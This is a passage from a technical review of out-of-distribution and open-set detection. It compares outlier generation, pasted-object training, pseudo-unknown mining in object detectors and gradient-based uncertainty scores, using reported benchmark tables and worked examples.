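1. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs the image from it, encodes a training image as a point $z$.
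2. A generator network takes $z$ and outputs the variances of a Gaussian distribution. A random draw from that distribution, $\epsilon$, is the distortion.
3. The autoencoder decodes $z + \epsilon$ into a new image.
4. One binary classifier compares the distorted codes with the real codes, and a second compares the new images with the real images. The generator's objective improves when the first classifier cannot separate its two groups and the second can.

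The resulting image has a code similar to that of a training image, but its pixels distinguish it from a real one. All the networks train in alternation until they converge.

GEN also gives evidence a more definite meaning. Each of the classifier's $K$ outputs learns to separate real samples of one class from the generated outliers, and its logit then approximates the logarithm of a ratio of densities. The exponential of the logit is the evidence:

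$$e_k \approx \frac{P_k(x)}{P_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

An image that is 100 times as likely under "horse" as under the outlier distribution gets about 100 units of evidence for "horse", while one that is 1/100 as likely gets about 0.01. This definition is attractive, but the quality of the ratio depends on the outliers in its denominator. Training does not constrain the ratio in regions that contain neither training images nor generated ones.

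Sensoy and colleagues repeated the 2018 paper's digit and CIFAR-10 tests with GEN and reported significantly better uncertainty estimates than those from the Bayesian networks and other methods of the time.

### From distant outliers to close ones

Hu and colleagues argued that distant outliers matter as much as close ones. Their method, WENN, gets both from the ordinary training of a Wasserstein generative adversarial network (WGAN). A WGAN has a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a critic, which scores how real an image looks. The average score of real images minus that of generated ones estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is large at first, when the generator produces something like noise, and shrinks as the images improve.

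WENN starts from an evidential classifier that already performs well on the known classes. In each round, the critic trains for two steps, the generator for one and the classifier for one. The classifier's step lowers its usual loss on real images and raises its vacuity on generated ones, so over the run it trains on outliers at every distance from the known classes. An ordinary WGAN would eventually generate convincing images of the known classes, which the classifier should not learn to reject, so Hu and colleagues added a term to the generator's objective that favours images with high vacuity under the current classifier. They stop training when the distance between generated and real images settles, because further training could undo what the classifier learned from the distant outliers generated early on.

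That added term makes WENN similar to mining. In both, the classifier's own uncertainty influences which samples it later learns to reject, and an error in the uncertainty score can carry over into the training data.

Hu and colleagues compared WENN with GEN, with the 2018 evidential network and with Outlier Exposure. Outlier Exposure trains a softmax classifier to give equal class probabilities on a large set of real images. The table shows some of their AUROC values, with the known dataset first in each pair. SVHN is the set of house-number photographs.

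| Method | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.952 |
| Evidential network, 2018 | None | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.529 |
| GEN | Generated, close | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.502 |
| Outlier Exposure | Real | 0.860 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| WENN, vacuity | Generated, distant to close | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The real outliers helped in the two easier pairings, which compare photographs of objects with photographs of numbers. They made no difference against CIFAR-100, whose images look much like those of CIFAR-10. In that hardest case, training with GEN's outliers improved on the 2018 network by nine points but still did worse than plain softmax. It made no difference for the network trained on house numbers.

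WENN scored 0.995 on the hardest pair even though it was trained without real outliers. The next best score there was 0.925, from a method that did use them. The comparison calls for some caution, because Hu and colleagues ran every method themselves, mostly on a different network architecture from the one GEN was designed with. They also considered OOD detection performance when tuning WENN's settings, but left the competitors at their defaults. Finally, they scored GEN and the 2018 network by entropy, as the papers behind those methods recommend, but WENN by vacuity. This difference in scoring explains little of the gap, since WENN still reached 0.986 when scored by entropy.

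### Outliers for text

Generators of this kind do not carry over to text, because words are discrete and cannot be adjusted by small numerical amounts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, Hu and Khan (2021) instead used Wikipedia sentences from the WikiText-2 corpus and artificial points in the embedding space, where the network represents text as continuous numbers.

To make an off-manifold sample, the method adds a little random noise to the embedding of a training sentence. It then computes the gradient of the classification loss and moves every coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. This amount, 0.01 in the experiments, should be enough to take the point outside the region that real sentences occupy (the data manifold). A larger move makes the points useless, while a much smaller one may leave them among real sentences, where training on them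 can damage confidence on known inputs. Training raises vacuity on both kinds of outlier.

Hu and Khan fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on three datasets: newsgroup articles (20News), short questions (TREC) and film reviews labelled by sentiment (SST). The first three columns below show the mean AUROC over five outside datasets. The last column shows a single test, with SST as the known data and film reviews from the website IMDB as the unknown data.

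| Classifier | Outliers in training | 20News | TREC | SST | SST / IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | None | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.631 |
| Evidential | Wikipedia | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.878 | 0.795 |
| Evidential | Off-manifold | 0.953 | 0.827 | 0.895 | 0.959 |
| Evidential | Both | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.919 | 0.977 |
| Softmax | Wikipedia | 0.986 | 0.953 | 0.867 | 0.835 |

Most of the improvement comes from having outliers at all. An ordinary softmax classifier trained with the Wikipedia sentences does far better than an evidential one trained without them. Switching that softmax classifier to evidential outputs adds half a point to about four points to the averages.

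The two sources also fail on different kinds of unknown text. Wikipedia sentences work well when that text is plainly different, but much less well on IMDB reviews, which resemble the training data. Off-manifold samples show the reverse pattern and can make detection worse. With TREC as the known data and image captions as the unknown, they lowered AUROC from 0.910 to 0.592. Random strings of words did not help as outliers. Similarly, noise images had only a weak effect on CIFAR-100 in experiments by Hein and colleagues.

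The IMDB result is harder to interpret, however, because both datasets consist of film reviews with positive or negative sentiment. A sentiment classifier trained on one could reasonably label the other. A high AUROC shows that the network can tell the two sources apart, but not that it should reject the second.

### Reconstructing inputs from the classifier

*TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, December 2025) describes a more recent method that generates its own samples and applies a selection rule similar to mining to them. It adds a "garbage" class to an ordinary softmax classifier and initially fills it with random noise. Each epoch, or pass through the data, then consists of training, inversion and exclusion, which give the method its name.

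In the first stage, the classifier trains on the labelled images and the current contents of the garbage class. In the second, a generator learns to run the classifier backwards: given a target list of class probabilities, it produces an image for which the classifier outputs that list. A diversity term discourages it from producing the same image repeatedly. In the third stage, the method scores each reconstructed image by

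$$U(p) = 1 - \frac{n+1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \left( p_i - \frac{1}{n+1} \right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of known classes. $U$ is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when the probabilities are equal. Images that score above a threshold join the garbage class for the next epoch. The threshold is the mean score of the real training images plus half their standard deviation, so it falls as the classifier becomes more confident. About 1,000 images per class move over in each of the 20 epochs.

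Because $U$ comes from softmax probabilities, it cannot separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence, and TIE is not an evidential method. It is relevant here because its loop gives the garbage class gradually harder samples, as in WENN. Early reconstructions look like noise, and later ones look like blurred examples of the known classes.

At test time, TIE rejects an input if the classifier assigns it to the garbage class, and otherwise applies a threshold to a second score. Suhail and colleagues report near-perfect detection for models trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their second score was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the known classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the MNIST model accepted on average 0.18% of the OOD images not already assigned to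 the garbage class, and the Fashion-MNIST model accepted 3.0%. When the second score was instead $U$, the score used to choose the training samples, the MNIST model accepted 7.5% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 45.5% of the house numbers that reached this stage.

Digits and clothing on plain backgrounds are easy to tell from colour photographs, and the results do not extend to harder data. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the garbage class caught 83.6% of CIFAR-100 images. Of the remainder, the best of four scores accepted 66% and Mahalanobis distance accepted 94%, so even with the best score, roughly 11% of all CIFAR-100 images would pass both checks. The loop does seem to matter, since a garbage class that contained only the initial noise caught 39.2% of CIFAR-100 images.

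### Pasting objects into scenes

Outliers are easier to fabricate for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and paste them at random sizes and positions into street scenes from Cityscapes, a driving dataset. They use only objects from classes that Cityscapes does not cover. The pasted pixels serve as outliers and the rest of the scene as known data.

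An elephant pasted onto a motorway scene looks little like the debris a car might meet. Hölle and colleagues expect this mismatch and use evidential learning to limit its effect. They leave the pretrained image network unchanged and train a small classifier on its features with two outputs, one for known pixels and one for outliers. Each output gives a Dirichlet parameter equal to the evidence plus one, and a pixel's score is the ratio $\alpha_{\text{out}}/\alpha_{\text{in}}$. For example, a road pixel with 99 units of evidence for "known" and none for "outlier" scores 1/100. A pixel that resembles neither the scenes nor the pasted objects should have little evidence either way, which gives a score near 1. An ordinary binary classifier has no such neutral score for unfamiliar features. In their tests, it tended to classify features as outliers with growing confidence the further they lay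 from the training data, which can cause false alarms on rare but harmless parts of known objects.

They trained both versions on the same features and pasted objects, and tested them on five driving benchmarks. The false positive rate is the share of known pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of outlier pixels. It averaged 4.41% for the ordinary classifier and 2.50% for the evidential one, and average precision rose from 87.4% to 90.9%. The largest gain came on a benchmark of real boxes and pallets, which differ most from the pasted objects. The false positive rate there fell from 6.63% to 1.20%. Since only the output and loss changed, this is fairly direct evidence that evidential training makes imperfect outliers more useful.

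Hölle and colleagues' claim to the lowest average false positive rate among current methods is weaker, because the averages cover different benchmarks. They report an average of 3.52% for UNO, a detector with more training data, but the four individual rates they list for it average 2.4%. Their own method averages 2.8% on the same four benchmarks.

Their detector also tends to miss tyres and parts of trailers on unknown objects, because Cityscapes vehicles have the same parts. Wu and colleagues' mined samples have the same problem, because they mix known and unknown features in a similar way.

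### What mining saves and what it gives up

| Source | Extra cost | Realism | Closeness to known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second real dataset | Finding it and removing known classes | Real inputs from another setting | Depends on the dataset |
| GEN and WENN | Training a generator and its opponents | Artificial images | Close for GEN, distant to close for WENN |
| Off-manifold samples | An extra gradient computation | Points that match no actual text | Very close |
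| TIE | Training a generator in every epoch | Artificial images, noisy at first | Distant to close |
| Pasted objects | Outlined objects from a second dataset | Real objects in implausible places | Varied |
| Mined region proposals | Scoring candidates that the detector already produces | Real content in its natural place | Often close, sometimes a known object |

Obtaining a suitable second dataset is harder in some fields than in others. Hu and Khan call auxiliary text inexpensive, since large and varied corpora are easy to obtain. For a detector, somebody has to check that the borrowed images contain none of the known classes, and repeat the check whenever the list of classes grows. Mining needs no outside data, and its samples have the lighting, scale and background found where the detector will be used. A pasted object lacks these, and a network might learn to detect the seam around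 it.

Mining gives less assurance that the labels are correct. Hölle and colleagues know that their pasted objects are outliers because they chose the classes. Mining labels a proposal as an outlier only because its uncertainty score is high, and the proposal may be a badly lit car or a patch of grass. Mining also cannot supply anything that the training images do not contain. The text experiments suggest that close outliers are no substitute for varied ones, which is a reason to supplement mined samples with an outside dataset where a suitable one exists.

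The choice also depends on the task. CIFAR-10 images each show one labelled object and little else, so there is almost nothing to mine, and real outliers from another dataset or generated ones are the practical option. Photographs of whole scenes contain many unlabelled objects that can be mined.

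## How are uncertain samples selected from labelled training images?

A detector can mine pseudo-OOD samples as it trains, because each training step already produces region proposals and a class output for each. Selecting the uncertain proposals adds little computation beyond sorting them. Han and colleagues report that OpenDet, with mining and all its other additions, took 1.4 hours to train, compared with 1.2 hours for the plain detector.

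### One training step

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Generalized Few-Shot Open-Set Object Detection*, use much the same procedure as OpenDet for their few-shot detector, FOOD. In each training step, both detectors do the following:

1. Take a mini-batch, the small set of images that the network processes before each update of its weights. Both detectors use 16 images.
2. Generate region proposals for these images.
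3. Compare each proposal with the labelled boxes. If it overlaps one of them enough, it goes into the foreground group $F$, and otherwise into the background group $B$.
4. Classify every proposal and compute an uncertainty score $s$ from the class outputs.
5. Sort each group separately by the score.
6. Take the $k_F$ most uncertain foreground proposals and the $k_B$ most uncertain background proposals.
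7. Train the unknown output on the selected proposals, update the weights, and start again with the next mini-batch.

The set of proxy OOD samples for one step is therefore

$$\mathcal{O} = \operatorname{top}_{k_F}(F; s) \,\cup\, \operatorname{top}_{k_B}(B; s)$$

Only the updated weights carry over to the next step. The next time the network sees the same image, it rescores the image's proposals and may select different ones.

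OpenDet takes only three proposals from each group, and FOOD takes only three from the foreground and twelve from the background. Han and colleagues keep $k$ low because most proposals with a known label do show a known object, so the network shouldn't be taught that all of them might be unknown. They sort the groups separately because background proposals usually far outnumber foreground ones and would crowd them out of a single list. Neither paper derives its ratio from theory, and experiments informed the settings in both.

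The scores mean little at the start of training, when the classifier's outputs are close to arbitrary. OpenDet therefore starts mining after a warm-up of about 100 mini-batches.

Han and colleagues also adapted the procedure to RetinaNet, a detector that classifies a dense grid of boxes directly instead of generating proposals first. RetinaNet has no background class, so they mined only foreground boxes. They raised $k$ from three to ten because the grid contains many more boxes than a set of proposals. The right value of $k$ may therefore depend on the detector.

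### What each group can contribute

Some background proposals contain unlabelled objects, and the ordinary classification loss trains the detector to classify these objects as background. Mining adds a second training signal for classifying them as unknown.

The number of unlabelled objects depends on the training images. In one benchmark, Su and colleagues divide the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, into ten ordinary known classes, five few-shot classes and five unknown classes. They warn that the five unknown classes may already appear as unlabelled background in the training images, which would bias the test. In a second benchmark, the unknown classes are 40 COCO classes that, by their account, barely appear in the training images. Unknown rejection on this benchmark still became much worse when they stopped mining the background. If those classes really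 are rare in the training images, most of the benefit must come from other things in the background, from which the network apparently learns something general about what is not a known object.

Foreground proposals need a different justification. Each one overlaps a labelled object, so those selected usually show a known object, and the "unknown" label is literally wrong. Han and colleagues argue that uncertain proposals may lie in the same part of the network's feature space as real unknown objects. For example, a horse seen from an odd angle may have features far from those of other horses, in a region where a zebra's features could also fall. Training the unknown output on that horse moves the boundary of the unknown class closer to the typical horses. A foreground proposal can also include part of an unknown object, as in the car and tyre example that Wu and colleagues describe.

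OpenDet samples pseudo-unknowns equally from the background and from known classes, and Han and colleagues found that leaving out the background made it worse at detecting both known and unknown objects. Su and colleagues, who sort earlier detectors by which of these two sources they use, nevertheless list OpenDet among those that select from known classes.

### From class probabilities to evidential uncertainty

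Han and colleagues tried two scores for OpenDet, both computed from softmax probabilities. They first selected either the samples with the highest entropy or those whose largest class probability was lowest.

These rules can disagree. Suppose one proposal has a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, and another has 0.55 for one class and 0.09 for each of five others. The rule based on top probability selects the first proposal, because its top probability is lower. The entropy rule selects the other, because its probability is spread over more classes and its entropy is 1.41, compared with 0.69 for the first.

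Wu and colleagues describe OpenDet as a maximum-entropy method. But its published results exactly match those of the lowest-top-probability rule on all four measures in Han and colleagues' comparison, and differ from those of the entropy rule. The default therefore appears to be the lowest top probability.

Both of OpenDet's scores include the probability of the unknown class. Once the network gives a zebra a 0.9 probability of being unknown, the zebra has a high top probability and low entropy, so it drops down the ranking. Mining then selects other proposals, which may be useful, but the clearest pseudo-unknowns stop being selected soon after the network learns them.

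FOOD replaces these scores with an energy score that leaves out the unknown class:

$$E_{\text{cond}} = -\log \sum_{c \neq \text{unknown}} e^{z_c}$$

The sum covers the known classes and the background. Su and colleagues reason that objects from classes the network was not taught should often produce low logits, and therefore high energy, because the network never learned to respond to them. They exclude the unknown logit because no real unknown samples exist to train it, so it would only add interference. As a result, a zebra stays high in the ranking even after the unknown output begins to respond to it.

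Unlike OpenDet's scores, energy can separate the horse and zebra photographs in the earlier softmax example, which have identical class probabilities. Their energies are about −6.0 and −1.0, respectively, so FOOD's rule would select the zebra first. FOOD computes each logit as 20 times the cosine similarity between the proposal's features and the class's weights. High energy therefore means that the features have low cosine similarity to the weights of every known class and of the background.

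In *HSIC-based Moving WeightAveraging for Few-Shot Open-Set Object Detection*, Su, Zhang and Zhou (2023) switched to evidential uncertainty for the successor, FOODv2. They estimated it from a Dirichlet distribution and again mined both foreground and background proposals. They also studied how the number of pseudo-unknown samples varies with IoU, and used the result to design a training objective that accounts for how well a box fits its object.

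FOODv2 reportedly improved mean unknown recall by 12.87% on the COCO benchmark. It also introduced a new objective and averaged the network's weights over time, so this improvement doesn't show that evidential scores select better samples. The change of score may even be small, since vacuity and energy rank proposals identically when evidence is exponential and both scores use the same outputs.

### An evidential detector that does not mine

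An evidential detector need not mine at all. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evidential and Class Separable Open Set Object Detection*, train their Evidential Object Detector (EOD) without pseudo-unknown samples or an unknown output. They use vacuity only at test time, in three steps:

1. For each box that the detector assigns to a known class, change the class to "unknown" if the vacuity is above 0.02.
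2. For each proposal that the detector assigns to the background, report an unknown object if the vacuity is above 0.01.
3. Remove duplicate boxes among the unknown detections.

These thresholds are small because EOD computes evidence with the exponential function. With the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a vacuity of 0.02 corresponds to a total evidence of roughly 1,000, and 0.01 to roughly 2,000. The background needs the lower threshold because the detector tends to produce more evidence for background than for objects.

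Results from EOD separately confirm one assumption behind mining, that vacuity picks out unknown objects the detector has discarded as background. Wang and colleagues observed that background proposals with high uncertainty are likely to contain unknown objects. On a test set with 20 unknown classes, average precision for the unknown class was 12.68 when they checked only the boxes assigned to known classes, 14.40 when they also checked the background with the same threshold, and 16.55 when they checked the background with the lower threshold.

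This only partly supports background mining. Half of the images in Han and colleagues' test set are COCO photographs chosen because they contain unknown objects, whereas a training batch may contain few unknown objects or none. EOD also applies vacuity after training, while a mining detector has to rank proposals from early in training.

In the EOD paper's own comparison, EOD made fewer absolute open-set errors on this test set than OpenDet (8,989 against 11,737) and had higher average precision for unknown objects (16.55 against 14.07). The two detectors also differ in their losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mining, but it does show that a detector can be competitive without it. EOD requires someone to choose two thresholds, whereas OpenDet and FOOD need none at test time because they report an unknown object whenever the unknown class has the highest probability.

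### Labels from objectness and overlap

*UADet* (2024) keeps the idea of learning from the background but abandons both the uncertainty of the class outputs and the top-$k$ rule. Every background proposal gets a soft label, divided between "unknown" and "background":

$$q_{\text{unknown}} = o\,(1 - \mathrm{IoU}), \qquad q_{\text{background}} = 1 - q_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $o$ is the proposal's objectness score. A proposal around an unlabelled zebra, with objectness 0.95 and no overlap with labelled objects, is trained as 95% unknown and 5% background. A patch of grass with objectness 0.05 is trained almost entirely as background. A box with objectness 0.9 and an IoU of 0.33 with a labelled horse gets an unknown share of 0.60. Foreground proposals keep their known labels.

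The design addresses problems *UADet* identifies in earlier detectors that gave selected proposals a hard "unknown" label. Some of these proposals contained only background, such as grass. Others covered only part of an unknown object, such as a bear's head, which taught the detector to report fragments. Some earlier methods considered only proposals with no overlap, so they missed unknown objects next to known ones, such as a tennis racket in a player's hand.

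Objectness is a useful signal even for classes that the detector never learned. An ordinary region proposal network gave an objectness of at least 0.8 to 78.5% of the unknown objects it found. This figure doesn't measure how many high-scoring background proposals are unknown objects. Some of these proposals could be scenery or parts of known objects, which is why the overlap term matters.

On the same kind of test set with 20 unknown classes, *UADet* had an unknown recall of 59.03%, compared with 37.65% for OpenDet, and a slightly higher mAP on the known classes. With objectness alone, unknown recall was nearly as high at 58.61%, but average precision for unknown objects fell from 15.09 to 10.43, and mAP on known classes fell by about one point. Overlap therefore helps mainly by keeping parts of known objects out of the unknown class. The size of each signal's contribution is uncertain, because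 a second comparison in the paper gives different values for the same variants. Overlap alone had an unknown recall of 16.60% in the first comparison and 49.51% in the second. Using the two signals together gave the best recall in both comparisons.

### Where top-k selection goes wrong

An invented example shows how the rules differ on the same proposals. A detector has outputs for two known classes, car and horse, and for background and unknown. Five of its background proposals contain a zebra, a traffic cone, a tractor, a patch of grass and part of a labelled horse. The zebra produces a strong response for "horse", the cone a weak response for every output, and the tractor equally strong responses for "car" and "background".

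Suppose the objectness scores are 0.95, 0.70, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.90, in that order, and the last box has an IoU of 0.4 with the labelled horse. The logits are for car, horse, background and unknown. The vacuity column uses exponential evidence from all four logits.

| Proposal | Logits | Top probability | Entropy | Conditional energy | Vacuity | Unknown share, *UADet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
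| Zebra | (0, 6, 1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.07 | −6.01 | 0.010 | 0.95 |
| Traffic cone | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.48 | 1.27 | −1.55 | 0.412 | 0.70 |
| Tractor | (5, 0, 5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.73 | −5.70 | 0.013 | 0.90 |
| Grass | (0, 0, 5, 0) | 0.98 | 0.12 | −5.01 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| Part of a horse | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 0.44 | 1.06 | −2.76 | 0.193 | 0.54 |

If $k_B$ is three, both of OpenDet's scores select the cone, the tractor and the part of a horse. Conditional energy and vacuity both select the cone, the part of a horse and the grass. None of the four scores selects the zebra.

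**A fixed number of samples.** The grass is selected because the rule must always select three proposals, and the tractor has even lower energy than the grass because of its two strong logits. If the mini-batch contained only grass and labelled horses, the rule would still select three background proposals and train the network to classify them as unknown. Sorting the whole mini-batch together helps a little, since an image full of unlabelled objects can supply all three proposals, leaving none to be selected from an image without such objects. It doesn't help when the mini-batch contains no unknown objects.

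A threshold would avoid the quota, because it can select nothing. But the scale of the scores changes as the network trains, so a threshold that works early on may later select everything or nothing. OpenDet's loss partly fixes the quota's problem by giving little weight to a selected proposal when the network is already nearly certain of its original label, so the grass in the example would hardly count. FOOD's loss weights all the selected proposals within a group equally. *UADet* handles the problem most directly, since a proposal with low objectness keeps almost all of its background label however few unknown objects there are.

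Mistakes of this kind carry over into the finished detectors. Han and colleagues show a case in which OpenDet reports real background as an unknown object. ORE and OW-DETR, two open-world detectors, label pseudo-unknown samples automatically. Liang (2023) argues in *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* that these samples do not represent unknown objects well, which limits what the detectors can learn about such objects. The two detectors select samples by objectness or feature-map strength, so the problem is not confined to uncertainty scores.

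In the table, the part of a horse, a known object, outranks the untaught tractor under all four class-based scores. Blur, poor light, an unusual pose or a badly placed box can all make a known object uncertain, and none of these scores can separate such an object from an untaught one. The problem is worse for the foreground group, since almost everything in it is known.

Han and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that OpenDet sometimes labels poorly placed boxes around known objects as unknown. The usual clean-up step compares boxes only within a class, so it doesn't remove an "unknown" box that overlaps a correct "horse" box. The researchers say these extra boxes do not lower mAP on the known classes, which is plausible because the correct box is still there, but the user sees a false report of an unknown object.

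Su and colleagues tested whether their unknown output harms few-shot classes, which would be expected to suffer most because a class with only a few training examples tends to produce low logits and therefore high energy. The test showed no sign of this harm. With ten examples per class, mAP on the few-shot classes rose from 9.02 to 9.58 when they added the unknown output. That version also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce overfitting, so dropout may account for some of the gain. One possible reason for the lack of harm is that each selected proposal also keeps its original label in the ordinary classification loss, which continues to pull it towards its own class.

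FOOD's precision on unknown objects is much less reassuring. In the same ten-example setting, only 6.48% of the objects it reported as unknown matched a labelled unknown object in the test images. Su and colleagues point out that the test images also contain unlabelled unknown objects, and that correctly detecting one counts as an error. The true precision must therefore be higher, but measuring how much higher would require labelling more objects.

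Some unknown objects have low uncertainty. The zebra has the lowest in the table under every class-based score. It would still come last if FOOD's quota of twelve background proposals replaced the quota of three, and it would almost never be selected in a real mini-batch with hundreds of candidates. Yet the zebra is the kind of object that causes open-set errors, because the detector confidently classifies it as a horse.

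Training creates a second version of this problem. If the ordinary loss trains the detector to classify an unlabelled zebra confidently as background, the detector's uncertainty about the zebra falls and mining stops selecting it. Mining therefore has to find the zebra before the detector becomes confident.

One of Han and colleagues' experiments fits this account. They first trained a detector without the unknown output, then added the output and its mining in a separate fine-tuning stage. This was clearly worse than training everything together from the start. Wilderness impact, where lower is better, was between 17.0 and 18.0 in the three versions they tried, compared with 14.95 for joint training, and mAP on the known classes was about 1.5 to 2 points lower. The reason is uncertain, since training the parts together may help in other ways.

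*UADet* does not depend on class outputs. The zebra has the highest unknown share in the table because its objectness is high and it overlaps no labelled box, even though the classifier mistakes it for a horse. This independence from class outputs could explain much of the gap in unknown recall between *UADet* and OpenDet. However, the region proposal network that scores objectness also learns from labelled known objects, and about a fifth of the unknown objects it found had an objectness below 0.8. These receive a weaker unknown label, and objects that it fails to propose receive none.

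## Can gradients show uncertainty that the outputs miss?

Every class-based score missed the zebra in the last example because the detector confidently classified it as a horse. Some researchers therefore compute uncertainty from gradients inside the network, which show how small changes in the underlying features would change the highest class score.

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, called channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that respond to some visual pattern. An attribution gradient is the derivative of the top class score $S_c$ with respect to one of those numbers, $A_{ij}^k$, at row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$:

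$$G_{ij}^k = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A positive gradient means a stronger response at that position would raise the class score, and a negative gradient means it would lower the score. If the gradient is zero, a small change there would not affect the score. These gradients are taken with respect to the features of a single input, and computing them leaves the network's weights unchanged. Training instead uses gradients with respect to the weights. Feature gradients are usually used to draw heat maps of the image regions behind a prediction.

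### Gradients on unfamiliar images

In *GAIA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that these heat maps were sensible for known images but meaningless for images from outside the known classes. To find out why, they examined the gradients of a ResNet34, a common convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. On OOD images, far fewer gradients were exactly zero, especially in the deeper layers. The average gradient of each channel was also noisier, with more extreme values.

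They built one score on each observation. GAIA-Z uses the share of non-zero gradients in each channel, where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{HW}\,\big|\{(i,j) : G_{ij}^k \neq 0\}\big|, \qquad \text{GAIA-Z} = \sqrt{\sum_k D_k^2}$$

The sum runs over all channels in the chosen layers, and a higher score means a more suspicious input.

Chen and colleagues support the score by proving that a feature gets zero importance in the heat map if its gradient is zero throughout the analysis. The proof explains why dense gradients make a messy heat map, but not why OOD images should have dense gradients, so the case for GAIA-Z is mostly empirical.

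GAIA-A also averages the gradient in each channel, but it takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all $C$ classes instead of the top class score. It then divides the size of each channel's average by the square root of a similar average at the last layer. This divisor depends on the network's confidence, because the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $1 - C p_c$, which is zero for every class when the probabilities are equal. A small divisor gives a high score, so GAIA-A combines output uncertainty with gradients from deeper inside the network.

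The table shows the share of OOD images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of known images. Lower is better, and each value is an average over four or five OOD datasets.

| Known data and network | Largest softmax probability | Energy | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 50.6% | 39.8% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 46.3% | 40.1% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 29.1% | 69.0% |
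| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 81.3% | 81.6% | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 77.0% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 37.4% |

The four scores in each row come from the same trained network, so the differences come from the scores. This is good evidence that gradients can reveal something that class outputs miss. An ImageNet test of GAIA-A's two parts also supports this. The inner gradients alone let through 56.7% of OOD images and the last-layer gradients alone let through 67.0%, but the two combined let through only 37.4%.

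However, the advantage is uneven. With WideResNet40, GAIA-Z did worse than energy on TinyImageNet. It let through 53.3% of the images when the known data were CIFAR-10 and 87.1% when they were CIFAR-100, compared with 41.7% and 76.8% for energy. The tests also leave out the hard pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, ASH, which modifies the network's activations, let through 32.2% of unknown images, fewer than either version of GAIA, although Chen and colleagues note that it needs careful tuning.

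The GAIA paper describes its method as free of hyperparameters, but users still have to choose the layers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet34, the AUROC of GAIA-Z was 0.671 in the first of the network's four blocks and 0.988 in the last. On ImageNet, it was 0.496 (about chance) in the first block and 0.869 in the last.

Chen and colleagues report poorer results on vision transformers, which they attribute to how these models encode position. Another likely reason is that exact zeros come largely from ReLU units, which pass no gradient when their input is negative. Many transformers use smoother activations whose slope is almost never exactly zero, so GAIA-Z has few zeros to count.

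GAIA scores whole images at test time and does not mine samples. Attribution gradients can also help create outliers. In *Image based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi (2026) added these gradients to known images to disrupt the features that identify a class. Two detectors instead use attribution gradients to mine region proposals.

### The gradient score of Wu and colleagues

The few-shot detector that Wu and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025 produces enormous amounts of evidence, which makes the value of its vacuity nearly useless. Its default mining score does not use the evidence at all. For each region proposal, the detector does the following:

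1. Compute the cosine similarity between the proposal's features and the text prompt of each known class, and keep the highest.
2. Compute the gradient of that similarity with respect to every value in an intermediate feature map.
3. In each channel, count the non-zero gradients.
4. In each channel, add up the absolute values of the gradients.
5. Multiply the count by the sum, and average the products over all channels.

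As a formula, with $C$ now the number of channels, the score is

$$A_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{k=1}^{C} \Big( \sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[G_{ij}^k \neq 0] \Big) \Big( \sum_{i,j} |G_{ij}^k| \Big)$$

The detector mines the proposals with the highest values. Step 1 leaves out the unknown output, as FOOD's energy score does.

The count raises the score of proposals with dense gradients. Suppose a feature map has two channels with four positions each, and one proposal has gradients of (0.2, 0, 0, 0) and (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0). Multiplying each channel's number of nonzero gradients by their total magnitude gives 1 × 0.2 and 2 × 0.2, which average 0.3. Another proposal has gradients of 0.05 or −0.05 at all eight positions, so both products are 4 × 0.2 and the average is 0.8. The second proposal scores more than twice as high, although the total magnitude is 0.4 in both cases. The count comes from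 GAIA. Wu and colleagues report that the magnitude alone worked well, and that they added the count to reduce the harm to known classes. If a layer has no exact zeros, the count is the same everywhere and only the magnitude affects the ranking.

The mathematics of cosine similarity gives some idea of what the magnitude measures. Let $R$ be the final feature vector of a proposal and $s$ its similarity to the best-matching prompt. The gradient of $s$ with respect to $R$ has length

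$$\left\| \frac{\partial s}{\partial R} \right\| = \frac{\sqrt{1 - s^2}}{\|R\|}$$

When $s$ falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the numerator rises by only about 1%, from 0.968 to 0.980, while the evidence for that class falls by a factor of nearly 150. Halving the length of $R$ doubles the gradient but doesn't change the similarities, class probabilities or evidence. At this final layer, the gradient therefore depends much more on the length of $R$ than on the similarities that determine the evidence.

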